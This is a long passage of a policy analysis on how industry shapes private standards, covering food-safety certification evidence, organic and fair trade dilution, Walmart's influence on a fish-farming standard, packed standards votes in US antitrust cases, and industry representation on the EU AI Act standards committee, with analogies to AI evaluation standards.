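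These stories are weaker evidence of how often audits fail than they seem. Primus passed 98.7% of the businesses it audited in 2010, so almost any outbreak at one of them would have followed a pass. The same figure suggests that buyers learned very little from a pass. To find out whether certificates carry any information, researchers have to compare contamination at certified and uncertified plants.

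### Whether certified plants are cleaner

The best recent comparison is of American poultry. Lim and colleagues matched government test results from 592 plants with the public registers of three GFSI-recognised programmes: SQF, BRCGS (formerly BRC) and FSSC 22000. The data covered October 2023 to March 2024 and included 13,837 tests for *Salmonella* and 7,519 for *Campylobacter*, another common cause of food poisoning. The main analysis used the roughly 7,500 samples that inspectors had tested for both, and adjusted for plant size and product type.

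Products from certified plants were 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to test positive for *Salmonella*, a large difference given that only 8.4% of all samples tested positive. For *Campylobacter*, which was found in 18% of samples, neither SQF nor BRCGS certification made a statistically significant difference. FSSC 22000 plants did much better, but the data included only two of them.

In *Do food safety certifications improve the safety of our food system?*, Hu and Zheng (2026) found much smaller effects in American meat, poultry and egg plants between 2015 and 2018. They estimate that BRC certification lowered the probability of a positive test by 0.3% for *Salmonella* and 2% for *Campylobacter*, and that SQF certification lowered it by 1% for *Campylobacter* and 0.4% for *Listeria*. *The Impacts of Food Safety Certification on Producers’ Safety Outcomes*, a working paper that used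 the same statistical method, called the link between certification and test results "weak".

Certified plants seem somewhat cleaner, but it isn't clear that certification is the reason. Lim and colleagues looked at a single six-month period and could not compare plants before and after certification. Well-run plants may simply be more likely to seek a certificate. Customers who demand certificates may also make other demands. Walmart, for example, requires its poultry suppliers to have treatments that cut *Salmonella* by 99.99%. If certified plants sell to Walmart more often, some of the difference may be due to Walmart's own rule.

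The timing also weakens the case for crediting GFSI with the fall in *Salmonella* contamination. The share of young chicken carcasses that tested positive fell from 16.3% in 2005 to 3.5% in the year to April 2025. But major reductions came before GFSI-recognised certificates were widespread, and government rules and retailers' demands were changing at the same time.

The results may also have been modest because the benchmark sets no limits for pathogens on finished products. It requires plans, procedures, training and audits, and leaves any numerical limits to national law, certification programmes and individual buyers. Lim and colleagues suggest that GFSI could add stricter standards for test results. Similarly, an AI standard can either require developers to have a good process for finding dangers or set a level of danger that no released model may exceed. A developer could satisfy the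 process requirement and still release a dangerous model.

### Small suppliers

Stricter requirements cost more to meet, and firms further up the supply chain usually pay. Havinga and Verbruggen argue that GFSI has moved gradually partly because high costs could drive certified firms and certifiers out of the system.

Some programme owners responded by splitting their standards in two. The organisation behind Dutch HACCP, one of the first programmes that GFSI recognised, kept it as a local scheme for traditional producers and offered FSSC 22000 to firms that needed GFSI recognition. The farm standard GlobalGAP now also has two versions, one of which meets GFSI's requirements. The certifier DNV explains in *Time to get moving on GLOBALG.A.P. IFA v6 transition* that the other, the "Smart" version, which GlobalGAP does not submit to GFSI, suits most producers. A lighter standard saves small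 farms some work only if their customers accept it.

Small firms are less likely to be certified. In the American poultry data, only about a tenth of the samples from very small plants came from certified ones, compared with slightly more than half from small plants and most from large plants. Among small and very small plants, certified ones were about 7 percentage points less likely than uncertified ones to test positive for *Salmonella* and 6 points less likely to test positive for *Campylobacter*. Perhaps small plants learn more from the requirements because they have fewer specialists of their own, or perhaps only unusually good small plants can afford certification.

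Researchers have studied the effects on smallholders most closely in African countries that export vegetables to Europe. Andrew Graffham and colleagues reported in 2007 that the Kenyan exporters they surveyed had lost about 60% of their small growers while adopting EurepGAP, GlobalGAP's predecessor. Some exporters dropped growers who could not comply, and other growers withdrew. Certification required record-keeping, pesticide stores and training, and many of these costs were about the same for a tiny plot as for a large farm.

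Solomon Asfaw, Dagmar Mithöfer and Hermann Waibel followed 439 small Kenyan producers of export vegetables through the 2005–06 season. They found that growers who adopted the standard earned more, even after statistically adjusting for existing differences between adopters and other growers. Wealthier households with better access to information and labour were more likely to adopt, so poorer growers struggled to share in these gains.

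These findings are compatible, because a study of the growers who remain can find higher incomes even if most growers have left. A count of those who left cannot show how much they lost or that the standard was the only reason they left. Exporters may also prefer a few large farms because they are simpler to deal with.

*Trade, Standards, and Poverty* (Miet Maertens and Johan Swinnen, 2009) used surveys of export companies and rural households to study Senegal's vegetable exports to the European Union. Exports grew strongly even as standards tightened. The companies bought less from small contract farmers and grew more on their own large estates, where they hired local workers. Household incomes rose and poverty fell, and the poorest gained more from estate jobs than from contract farming. Maertens and Swinnen attribute these gains to the export trade as a whole, and their surveys cannot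 show how many small farms would have survived under looser standards.

Senegal was therefore a success for workers, but a few companies controlled more of the production. Similarly, if a costly common evaluation put a small AI developer out of business, its engineers might find good jobs at a large one. But their incomes would not reflect the loss of an independent developer, which matters a great deal if the concern is who controls the standard.

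### New methods

Harmonization can slow down new methods because many parties have to agree before a common standard changes. For example, GFSI took years to make some form of unannounced audit mandatory, even though the Peanut Corporation case had shown why such audits were needed. Havinga and Verbruggen attribute the delay to conflicting interests and resistance. New rules on auditors' training met similar trouble, because some programmes preferred their own exams and certification bodies feared the cost of several exams. BRCGS still requires only one unannounced audit every three years, so a plant can know the dates of the others.

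Individual buyers have moved faster, without having to wait for the benchmark to change. Within months of the Jensen Farms outbreak, many major retailers had begun testing cantaloupes for *Listeria*, *Salmonella* and other pathogens, according to the melons' distributor. Primus expected buyers to start requiring auditors to take swabs inside the plants they visited, and the FDA confirmed this. Costco was already testing ingredients for its fresh foods in 2009. But Baines and Soon warn that too much harmonization could make private standards lose their individuality.

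But buyers can also spread a new method before anyone knows whether it works. In 2006, a deadly outbreak of *E. coli* in bagged spinach led investigators to California's Central Coast, which grows more than 70% of the salad vegetables sold in the United States. They never established a definite cause, but suspicion fell on wild animals. Growers then came under pressure to keep wildlife out of their fields by clearing the bushes, grass and other vegetation around those fields.

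In *Comanaging Fresh Produce for Nature Conservation and Food Safety* (PNAS, 2015), Daniel Karp and colleagues examined the results by combining a detailed land-use map with about 250,000 tests of produce, irrigation water and rodents for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. The share of produce that tested positive for the dangerous type of *E. coli* rose more than tenfold between 2007 and 2013, despite extensive clearing of vegetation. It was highest on farms near land suitable for grazing livestock. They found no sign of more pathogens near wild vegetation without grazing, and the largest increases were on farms where growers had removed vegetation.

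This doesn't prove that clearing vegetation made the food more dangerous. Growers chose whether to clear, and those who already had a problem may have cleared more. Still, the data don't support a costly practice that also destroyed wildlife habitat. The pressure to clear came largely from buyers rather than GFSI's benchmark, so the study doesn't test harmonization. It does show how buyers can require a plausible precaution without evidence, and a grower who then wants to test an alternative risks losing customers.

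Broader evidence on standards and innovation comes from Germany. Knut Blind, Sören Petersen and Cesare Riillo, in *The Impact of Standards and Regulation on Innovation in Uncertain Markets*, published in Research Policy in 2017, used the German part of a Europe-wide survey of firms. They studied innovation efficiency, which is roughly how much innovation a firm gets for what it spends. The effect of formal standards and of government regulation depended on how uncertain the market was:

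| | Low market uncertainty | High market uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal standards | Lower innovation efficiency | Higher innovation efficiency |
| Government regulation | Higher innovation efficiency | Lower innovation efficiency |

Their explanation draws on theories of capture and unequal information. In a settled market, established firms know what they want from a standard and can use it to raise their rivals' costs. Regulators in an uncertain market know less than the industry and may write unsuitable rules, while a standards committee can pool what firms have learned.

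Because AI is probably closer to the uncertain kind of market, the German results give some limited support to industry standards over regulation. They come from a survey of firms in many industries, and other differences between those firms could account for part of the pattern. Innovation efficiency also measures what firms get for their money, not whether their products are safe. A standard could help developers bring out new models cheaply while leaving evaluators with outdated ways of testing them.

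## When large buyers weakened a standard and when they raised it: organic food, fair trade and farmed fish

GFSI belonged to large companies from the start. Organic food and fair trade began with farmers and campaigners who objected to the way such companies did business, and the companies joined once labelled products began to sell. Jaffee and Howard (2010), in *Corporate Cooptation of Organic and Fair Trade Standards*, argue that large firms then helped renegotiate the standards in ways that protected their profits and their existing methods of production, pricing and trade. But in the same decade, Walmart pushed for an industry-written standard for farmed fish to become more independent and somewhat more demanding.

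### Synthetic ingredients in organic food

In the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990, Congress told the US Department of Agriculture to replace differing state and private organic standards with one national standard. The Act also created a 15-member advisory board of farmers, processors, a retailer, a certifier, a scientist, three environmentalists and three consumer representatives. The department could not allow a synthetic substance unless the board had recommended it.

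The department's first draft, published in December 1997, did not rule out genetically modified crops, irradiation or sewage sludge. The public sent more than 275,000 comments, most of them hostile, and the final rule of 2000 banned all three.

Food processors later persuaded Congress to loosen the law. The 2000 rule let them use certain synthetic ingredients, such as some leavening agents and thickeners, in food labelled "organic". Arthur Harvey, a blueberry grower from Maine, sued, arguing that the Act forbade this, and a federal appeals court agreed in January 2005. The Organic Trade Association, whose members included Kraft and Dean Foods, then lobbied Congress to change the Act. That autumn Congress made such ingredients legal again through an amendment to the annual agricultural spending bill. The advisory board, where consumer and environmental representatives hold six of the 15 seats,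 had no vote on the amendment.

Defenders of the amendment replied that it only restored the rules under which companies had been selling organic food since 2002. The board would still have to approve each synthetic substance. Without the amendment, they argued, many products would lose the label and organic farmers would lose customers.

A claim of capture needs four pieces of evidence, and this case has three: a changed text, a group that gained, and open lobbying that connects the two. The fourth, a worse outcome for the public, is harder to establish. Congress weakened the standard compared with the Act as the court read it, but changed very little compared with what was already on the shelves. People who care most about purity will prefer the court's version, while those who want as much farmland as possible under organic management may prefer the amendment.

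### Fair trade coffee

Fair trade certification promises farmers a minimum price and a premium for community projects. In the United States, the non-profit TransFair USA licensed the label and charged companies a fee based on the volume they sold under it, so one very large customer could be worth more to it than many small ones. Starbucks signed up in 2000, while activists were preparing protests at its shops, and at first bought only about 1% of its coffee on fair trade terms. It was earning a reputation similar to that of small roasters that sold only fair trade coffee, at a fraction of the cost. Several of those roasters later left TransFair in protest.

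A bigger change came at the end of 2011, when TransFair, by then renamed Fair Trade USA, left the international fair trade system and opened its coffee certification to large estates. The international rules allowed only organisations of small farmers to certify coffee. Fair Trade USA argued that these rules shut out estate workers and farmers outside cooperatives, who were also poor. Estates can also supply large volumes more easily, which gave big buyers a reason to want the change. That doesn't show they caused it, and the evidence of their influence is weaker here than in the organic case.

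Supporters of working with large companies reasonably argue that strict terms do not help a farmer who cannot find a fair trade buyer. *Where now fair trade* (Doherty, 2013) cites strong evidence that the movement owes its economic success to its market-oriented approach, but also notes that many authors fear dilution if the movement deals with mainstream business uncritically.

Some farmers responded by starting their own label. In *Who's The Fairest of Them All?*, Jaffee and Howard describe the Small Producer Symbol, which an assembly of Latin American and Caribbean fair trade producers created. A rival label gives producers an alternative when they think a standard has been weakened, but it helps them only if shoppers can tell the labels apart. Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline are more optimistic about such rivalry, and argue that controversy over the environmental standards created by NGOs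 and firms will usually do more good than harm.

### How Walmart changed a fish-farming standard

van der Ven (2018), in *Gatekeeper power*, studied a case that went the other way. He interviewed ten people who worked on sustainability standards and used archived web pages to trace how the Best Aquaculture Practices (BAP) standard had changed.

Best Aquaculture Practices (BAP) started as the fish-farming industry's response to Greenpeace and other groups, which had attacked shrimp farming for destroying mangrove forests and overusing antibiotics. In 1999 the Global Aquaculture Alliance, a trade association, published a booklet of best practices that industry representatives had written with a little academic help. The conservation group WWF objected that nobody had consulted environmental groups or regulators. In 2003 the Alliance considered an independently verified label but rejected it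 as too costly, too complex and likely to create legal liability.

The Alliance later turned the booklet into standards for particular species and set up the Aquaculture Certification Council to certify farms. The two bodies had close financial ties, and the Alliance earned more revenue with each farm the council approved, so it had a reason to keep the standards easy and the inspections lenient.

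BAP wanted to lead the market and to support itself with its own income instead of foundation grants. Walmart was an obvious way to do both, because it was now interested in certified seafood and had a huge network of suppliers. By 2017 Walmart accounted for 14.5% of American grocery sales, about twice the share of its nearest competitor. From 2004 Conservation International, an environmental NGO, vetted possible certification partners for Walmart. It told BAP that BAP would be a good fit if it reorganised.

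BAP made three kinds of change:

- It separated standard-setting from inspection, following an international standard for certification bodies called ISO 65.
- It began to consult outsiders widely and set up an oversight committee with four members each from industry, NGOs, and universities or regulators.
- It strengthened its protection of wetlands and paid more attention to how much feed and fishmeal the farms used.

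On the committee, a standard needs a majority and the consent of at least two members from each group. Industry's four members therefore cannot pass anything alone, and even with all four academic members they still need two of the four NGO representatives. The rule also lets any three members of one group block a change, including one that would make the standard stricter.

However, the committee sends its recommendations to the sponsor's board for final approval (eFeedLink, 2022). Commenters on the draft procedures of Best Aquaculture Practices had already asked that the committee have equal weight with the board in choosing new projects, and that people outside the Alliance be able to help nominate the committee's first members.

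### What gives a buyer gatekeeper power

Van der Ven calls Walmart's influence gatekeeper power, meaning the ability to restrict or set conditions on others' access to people they need to reach. BAP could try to persuade thousands of fish farms one at a time, or it could satisfy Walmart and reach the farms through Walmart's purchasing contracts. Walmart could influence BAP without a seat on its committee because it could choose another standard.

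The same kind of power can work against the buyer. A respected NGO influences what campaigners and environmentally minded shoppers think of a company. Walmart wanted their approval, which gave Conservation International some power over Walmart.

According to van der Ven, a large buyer is likely to have more power over a standard when:

- its suppliers depend on it closely and have few other customers;
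- few other buyers are equally powerful;
- several rival standards compete for its business;
- production is spread over many small suppliers, so a standards body cannot easily approach them directly;
- the public pays little attention to the industry.

The last condition, like the rest of the list, concerns how much power a buyer has. Public attention also affects how the buyer uses that power, which is supposed to explain why Walmart behaved well. Walmart could have used the rivalry between fish standards to find the least demanding one, but farmed seafood was a frequent target of campaigns, so a weak certificate would have given the company little protection.

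By contrast, shoppers rarely see soy, much of which goes into animal feed. In 2014, WWF complained that European retailers were failing to support the main sustainability standard for soy. Two large Brazilian producer associations withdrew from that standard, objecting that it was too costly and strict and that the market didn't reward them for meeting it.

### How well the explanation holds up

Van der Ven presents his conditions as hypotheses. He chose the Walmart case because it was surprising and derived the conditions partly from it, so it cannot confirm them. His evidence about BAP's change comes mostly from the sponsor's own staff, whom he interviewed in December 2014, about ten years after Walmart's vetting began. He cites no interview with anyone at Walmart. The archived documents support some of the dates but cannot show what would have happened without Walmart.

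The timing also allows for other causes. BAP began to overhaul its procedures in late 2005, but the Alliance did not name the first members of the oversight committee until September 2008, according to SeafoodSource's *GAA Names Standards Oversight Committee Members* (2008). Meanwhile, WWF was organising talks that led to a competing standard, the Aquaculture Stewardship Council (ASC), and BAP may have wanted NGOs on its committee partly for that reason.

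It is also unclear how much credit Walmart deserves. Conservation International drew up the conditions, and BAP took them seriously because of Walmart's business. A buyer that relied on a trade association's advice might have used the same power to ask for weaker conditions.

Public criticism doesn't explain all the cases either. Starbucks was at least as exposed to campaigners as Walmart was, and it responded by buying a small amount of fair trade coffee. The cases also differ in who would have paid for doing more. Under fair trade, the coffee company pays through higher prices and licence fees. BAP's requirements fell mainly on fish farmers, and van der Ven acknowledges that this partly shielded Walmart from the cost of a stricter standard. A stricter organic standard would have forced the processors to reformulate their own products. In these few cases, the dominant firms supported a strict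 standard when somebody else paid for it and they risked being blamed for a weak one.

AI developers would bear much of the cost of a stricter common evaluation themselves, so they resemble the organic processors more than Walmart. But a dominant firm may accept the cost if it hurts competitors more. In a consultation by the Responsible Jewellery Council, for example, one industry representative asked for tougher new criteria that would rule out buying from unregistered small-scale miners. This would probably have raised costs for smaller competitors.

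Better procedures also don't guarantee better fish farms. Van der Ven reports no measurements of water quality, antibiotic use or mangrove loss before and after BAP's reforms. The new rules on wetlands and feed suggest that the standard's content became stricter too, but they have an effect only if farms change their practices. *Diffusion of Global Sustainability Standards*, a study of ASC's shrimp standard in Indonesia, warns that implementation can become "rather symbolic" where the capacity for change is limited.

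Even if all fifty farms on a bay stay within their limits, together they may still pollute it. When the marine conservationist Jenna Stoner joined BAP's oversight committee, she praised its review process but said there was "still a ways to go" on cumulative impacts (Global Seafood Alliance, *Shakuntala Thilsted, Jenna Stoner Join Standards Oversight Committee*).

### ISEAL's rules on who decides

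BAP changed its procedures to win a customer, whereas ISEAL, a global association of sustainability standards, makes balanced participation a condition of membership. The most detailed version of ISEAL's rules is in *Setting Social and Environmental Standards* (2014). ISEAL replaced this code and two others with a single code in March 2024, but says the older content is still relevant because the new code is largely consistent with it.

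The 2014 rules give outsiders two kinds of influence. The first is consultation. A standards body must accept public comments for at least 60 days, and for a new standard it must hold a second round of at least 30 days. It must look for groups that are missing from the consultation and help disadvantaged ones take part. It must then publish a summary of how it dealt with each important issue and send it to everyone who commented. Publishing the original comments is optional. The accompanying guidance states that a balance of interests among commenters "cannot be ensured".

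The second is a share in the decision. Any committee that decides a standard's content must be open to all stakeholders, be reasonably balanced, and include people the standard directly affects. It should seek consensus, which ISEAL defines as the absence of sustained opposition from any important group on a substantial issue. If it has to vote, the threshold must prevent any one group or type of stakeholder from controlling the result.

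ISEAL counts everyone with an economic interest as one "type", so an industry cannot gain control by giving separate blocks of seats to producers, processors and retailers. GFSI's committee, where companies hold every vote, would fail this test. The rule on balance is vaguer and would be difficult for an outside assessor to check, because ISEAL calls a committee reasonably balanced if all stakeholders "feel that their views are adequately represented".

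The best evidence on the effects of consultation comes from *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards* (van der Ven, 2022). Van der Ven and his assistants collected 7,945 comments from eight consultations by six standards bodies, covering products from farmed trout to jewellery. They recorded who made each comment and what the commenter requested, then checked whether the next version of the standard contained a matching change. They found one for only 7.8% of the comments.

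Requests to weaken a standard did much better than requests to strengthen it:

| Aim of the comment | Comments | Followed by a matching change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaken the standard | 845 | 240 (28.4%) |
| Strengthen the standard | 519 | 42 (8.1%) |

Industry wrote about two thirds of the comments whose authors could be identified. Both large and smaller companies asked for weaker rules. Small and medium-sized firms were somewhat more likely than others to get a change, and about half of their successful comments sought to weaken the standard, while only 2% sought to strengthen it. Industry comments overall were less likely than others to succeed, except when they asked for a weaker standard.

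The study has no comparison group of standards written without consultation, so it cannot show that consultation made these standards weaker than they would otherwise have been. Some drafts may have contained unworkable requirements that should have been removed, and a standards body that expects to compromise may start with a stricter draft than it wants. Also, 40% of all comments were anonymous. The Sustainable Agriculture Network's consultation was the largest, with 6,844 of the comments, but requests to weaken the text were the most successful kind at five of the six bodies, with ASC the exception.

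Public comments can make a standard much stricter, as they did with the American organic rules of 1997 to 2000. Those comments came from a mass campaign about three issues that anyone could understand. In the consultations in van der Ven's study, people were mostly asked to go through a technical document clause by clause, which suits organisations that can pay staff to do it. A consultation on AI evaluations would probably be more like these, since few members of the public could judge whether a proposed limit on computing power was too low.

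Consultation records also let a researcher who suspects capture compare comments with later drafts, as van der Ven did, and see whose requests succeeded. The records do not include private conversations held before the first draft. His results also cover comments rather than committee votes, so they do not show whether ISEAL's limit on the power of any one group keeps standards strict.

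## Committee votes on safety standards: electrical conduit, boilers and the European AI standards

Anyone can request a change to a standard during a public consultation, but only the standards body's voting members can make it. Companies have sometimes tried hard to control those votes. Two disputes, one about plastic electrical conduit and one about a boiler part, reached the US Supreme Court in the 1980s and exposed standards bodies and their members to antitrust claims. The European Union now relies on similar committees for much of the technical detail of its AI Act.

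### How steel makers voted out plastic conduit

Electrical conduit is the tubing that carries wires through a building's walls and floors. In 1980 almost all of it was steel. That year Indian Head began selling conduit made of PVC plastic and asked the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) to approve it in the 1981 edition of the National Electrical Code. NFPA is a private association, but many governments turn its code into law. At the oral argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), a lawyer said that 26 states had adopted the code word for word and 19 with amendments.

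A panel of experts rejected the proposal and then approved it, which sent it to NFPA's annual meeting for a simple majority vote. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members who would vote no. *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) reproduces the Supreme Court's account of what followed. The companies recruited 230 people, 155 of them through Allied, and paid more than $100,000 for their membership and attendance. The recruits included a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. Group leaders told them where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct the voting.

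The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. It would have passed if five of the 230 recruits had not voted. The steel companies had technically followed NFPA's rules, which gave a vote to anyone who had been a member for 30 days.

It is harder to show that the public was worse off. Allied's lawyer told the US Supreme Court that both lower courts had found scientific evidence that PVC conduit was hazardous in a fire. Indian Head's appeals within NFPA all failed, partly because the directors still had doubts about safety. NFPA approved the product in 1984, but only for three-storey buildings. The meeting may therefore have reached a defensible result, but it did not do so by weighing the evidence. Few of the recruits had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke to explain their opposition.

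Indian Head sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law triples. The trial judge set the verdict aside because of the *Noerr* doctrine, which allows companies to campaign together for laws that hurt their competitors. Allied argued that influencing the code amounted to lobbying legislatures, since so many of them copied it.

An appeals court disagreed, and so did seven of the nine US Supreme Court justices in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). They held that the NFPA could not count as a kind of legislature because it was a private association whose members had economic reasons to restrict competition. Following the association's rules was no defence if those rules did not stop members with a stake in the result from biasing it.

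### How a letter about boilers damaged a competitor

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote a boiler code that most states adopted as law. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell too low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a smaller competitor, sold one with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

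John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. With Hardin's help, they then prepared a letter asking ASME whether the code allowed a time delay. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted a reply implying that a device with a delay was unsafe. ASME sent the reply on its own letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

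Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer in 1972 and complained to ASME. James, by then chairman of the subcommittee, helped draft ASME's response. Customers continued to resist Hydrolevel's product, and the company sued. The other defendants settled, but ASME went to trial and lost.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. ASME was a non-profit society that had neither gained from the letter nor approved what James and Hardin did, but the majority held it liable because the two men had acted with its apparent authority. The majority also reasoned that making the society pay would give it a reason to supervise its volunteers more carefully.

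Hardin interpreted the boiler code without changing its text, and ASME's procedures let him do so without asking the rest of the committee. An AI evaluation standard would constantly raise similar questions of interpretation, such as whether a tester may give a model extra software tools or let it run for longer. Whoever answers those questions can make the test easier or harder without a committee vote.

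### Why antitrust law is a limited remedy

The two rulings made it risky to rig an American standards committee, but they protect competitors better than they protect the public. Indian Head and Hydrolevel could sue because they had lost sales. If all the large AI developers agreed on a test that missed a hazard, it might not hurt any competitor, and there might be no one with both the grounds and the money to bring an antitrust case.

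Lawsuits are also slow. The Supreme Court ruled eight years after the conduit vote and eleven years after the boiler letter, while an AI test can become outdated within months. The *Allied Tube* ruling covers only the harm a standard does through its own effect on the market. A company that persuades a government to write a weak test into law keeps its antitrust immunity.

In 2004 Congress gave standards bodies some protection from antitrust claims. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, courts must judge whether a body's conduct was reasonable rather than treat it as automatically illegal. A body qualifies only if its procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus.

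A dispute over cybersecurity tests, which Contreras also describes, is the closest of these cases to AI evaluation. In 2018 NSS Labs, a company that tests security products, sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization and several of its members. Most of the organization's members sold security products, and only a few tested them. NSS alleged that the defendants had agreed on standards that disadvantaged some testers, and then refused to deal with testers who did not comply.

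The Department of Justice told the court in 2019 that the organisation might be too unbalanced to qualify for the 2004 protection if NSS had described the membership correctly. AI developers who set up their own body to write evaluation standards could face the same objection.

### Limits on any one group's votes

The best-known American rules on balance come from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits more than 200 standards bodies. ANSI usually allows no interest group, such as producers, more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or more than half on other committees. If a group exceeds these limits, the committee must try to recruit from the missing groups, unless ANSI has approved a different formula. A separate rule forbids any company or group from dominating the process through its numbers, strength or leverage.

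These limits depend on how the committee defines an interest group. ANSI suggests producers, users and people with a general interest, but a committee can add others, such as retailers or insurers. If an AI committee counted model developers, cloud companies and chip makers as separate groups, those three could fill every seat. ISEAL's rule for sustainability standards avoids this problem by putting everyone with an economic interest in a single category.

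Mueller and Yoo are less worried about companies from different parts of the AI industry, because their competing priorities can stop any one of them from dominating. This is plausible when a standard would favour one kind of company over another, but competing priorities offer less protection when a weaker test would save all the companies money.

Seat limits also tend not to apply when members draft the text. Robert Hamilton, a law professor who studied the standards body ASTM in the 1970s, found that its voting committees met their quotas, but that smaller working groups, made up largely of industry experts, did much of the detailed drafting. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission raised the same problem in 1983.

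A vote can show broad agreement even when most of one group objects. Mueller and Yoo imagine a body in which civil society has 15% of the participants and most of them object to a proposal. The body could still declare a consensus if nearly everyone else agreed and it had made a genuine effort to resolve the objections. They suggest requiring consensus within each class of participants. This would prevent that outcome but, like the voting rule at Best Aquaculture Practices, would also let industry block a stricter standard.

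NFPA has made its meetings harder to pack. Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *What happens in Vegas stays in Vegas…(well, not this time)* describes a rule that limits voting to people who have been members for 180 days, six times as long as in 1980. The votes also count for less, since they are recommendations to NFPA's Standards Council, which decides based on the entire record (NFPA, 2024). A company would now have to persuade or control the council as well as pack the meeting.

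The losing side can appeal, but often to people from the same organisation. Indian Head's appeals went to NFPA's own council and board, and Hydrolevel's complaint came back to a subcommittee chaired by an executive of its competitor. ANSI can hear appeals as an outside body, but this doesn't always satisfy the person appealing. EC&M's *NEC survives ANSI appeal* reports that Bravin, who appealed over the electrical code, complained that the board had never addressed his main question of what counted as consensus.

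The European Union gives votes to countries instead of balancing interest groups. The European Commission can ask recognised standards bodies to write the technical standards that support a law. Under Regulation 2022/2480, adopted in December 2022, only representatives of the national standards bodies may accept or refuse such a request, approve new projects under it, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

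The rule had the most effect at ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, where companies are members and can vote directly. It had less effect at CEN and CENELEC, the other two European standards organisations, because their members were already national bodies.

### Who writes the standards for the EU AI Act

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021 to write standards for AI. The European Commission has asked it for standards on high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to manage staff or banks use to score borrowers. These standards cover areas such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. (A separate EU code of practice covers tests of the most capable general-purpose models.) A company that follows the finished standards can presume that it complies with the parts of the EU's AI Act they cover. The standards are voluntary,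 but following them will be the easiest way to show compliance. For most high-risk systems, the company will do the assessment itself.

The Act leaves the committee some decisions that are not really technical. For example, the risk remaining after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable", and a standard has to give that word some practical meaning. *Standardised bias?* describes a dilemma that some commentators see here. Standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle such questions, but the groups involved may disagree too much to reach a consensus.

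The committee does not publish a list of its members, so the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for its report *Bias baked in* (2025). It found 143 people who said they took part.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
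| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies and nearly a quarter from American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The count is approximate because people who advertise their work on LinkedIn may differ from those who do not. It also treats all companies as one group, although some mainly buy AI from others. Still, the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry remained the majority, which it called "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that civil society had clearly sent more experts than it does for other product safety laws.

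If ANSI's one-third limit applied and all companies counted as one group, their share of this sample would exceed it even without the consultants. But national delegations vote on the final standards rather than JTC 21's individual members, so it matters most who influences the delegations.

A multinational can join the national standards body of each country where it has a branch. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and all turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled experts from one company supporting each other while representing different countries.

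For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and heard similar accounts. Some said that large technology companies place staff on several national committees to influence international standards, on which each country has one vote. Regulation 2022/2480 stops companies from voting directly, but it can do little about a company that helps decide how several countries vote.

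Few other organisations have the money and time to compete. Participants usually pay membership fees to a national body, and one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another contrasted well-paid company specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Small companies and people from poorer countries have the same difficulty.

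The specialists gain an advantage before any vote. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company can submit its own internal policy, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said many participants preferred best-practice standards to enforceable requirements.

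This evidence shows that large companies have a motive and an opportunity to weaken requirements, but not that they have weakened any particular one. Tracing a change to the companies that wanted it would be very difficult, because CEN and CENELEC forbid participants to reveal other attendees' names or employers. Van der Ven could match requests to changes in sustainability standards only because the comments and drafts were public.

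### What the Commission can check

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defends the process and calls transparency a key principle of the standards organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 and found it hard to reconcile recent case law with the Commission's statement that it was not responsible for the process or its outcome.

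In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work closely. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers without votes, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. The Commission will also assess the finished standards. If it finds a standard inadequate, it can refuse to publish the reference that gives companies the presumption of compliance. After publication, a member state or the European Parliament can still object.

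This veto is a stronger safeguard than most at GFSI because it lets a public authority reject the industry's text. But the Commission says it cannot interfere in the technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. A committee could therefore choose the least demanding of several acceptable methods. The Commission also told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts represented, so it may not notice when several delegations speak for the same company.

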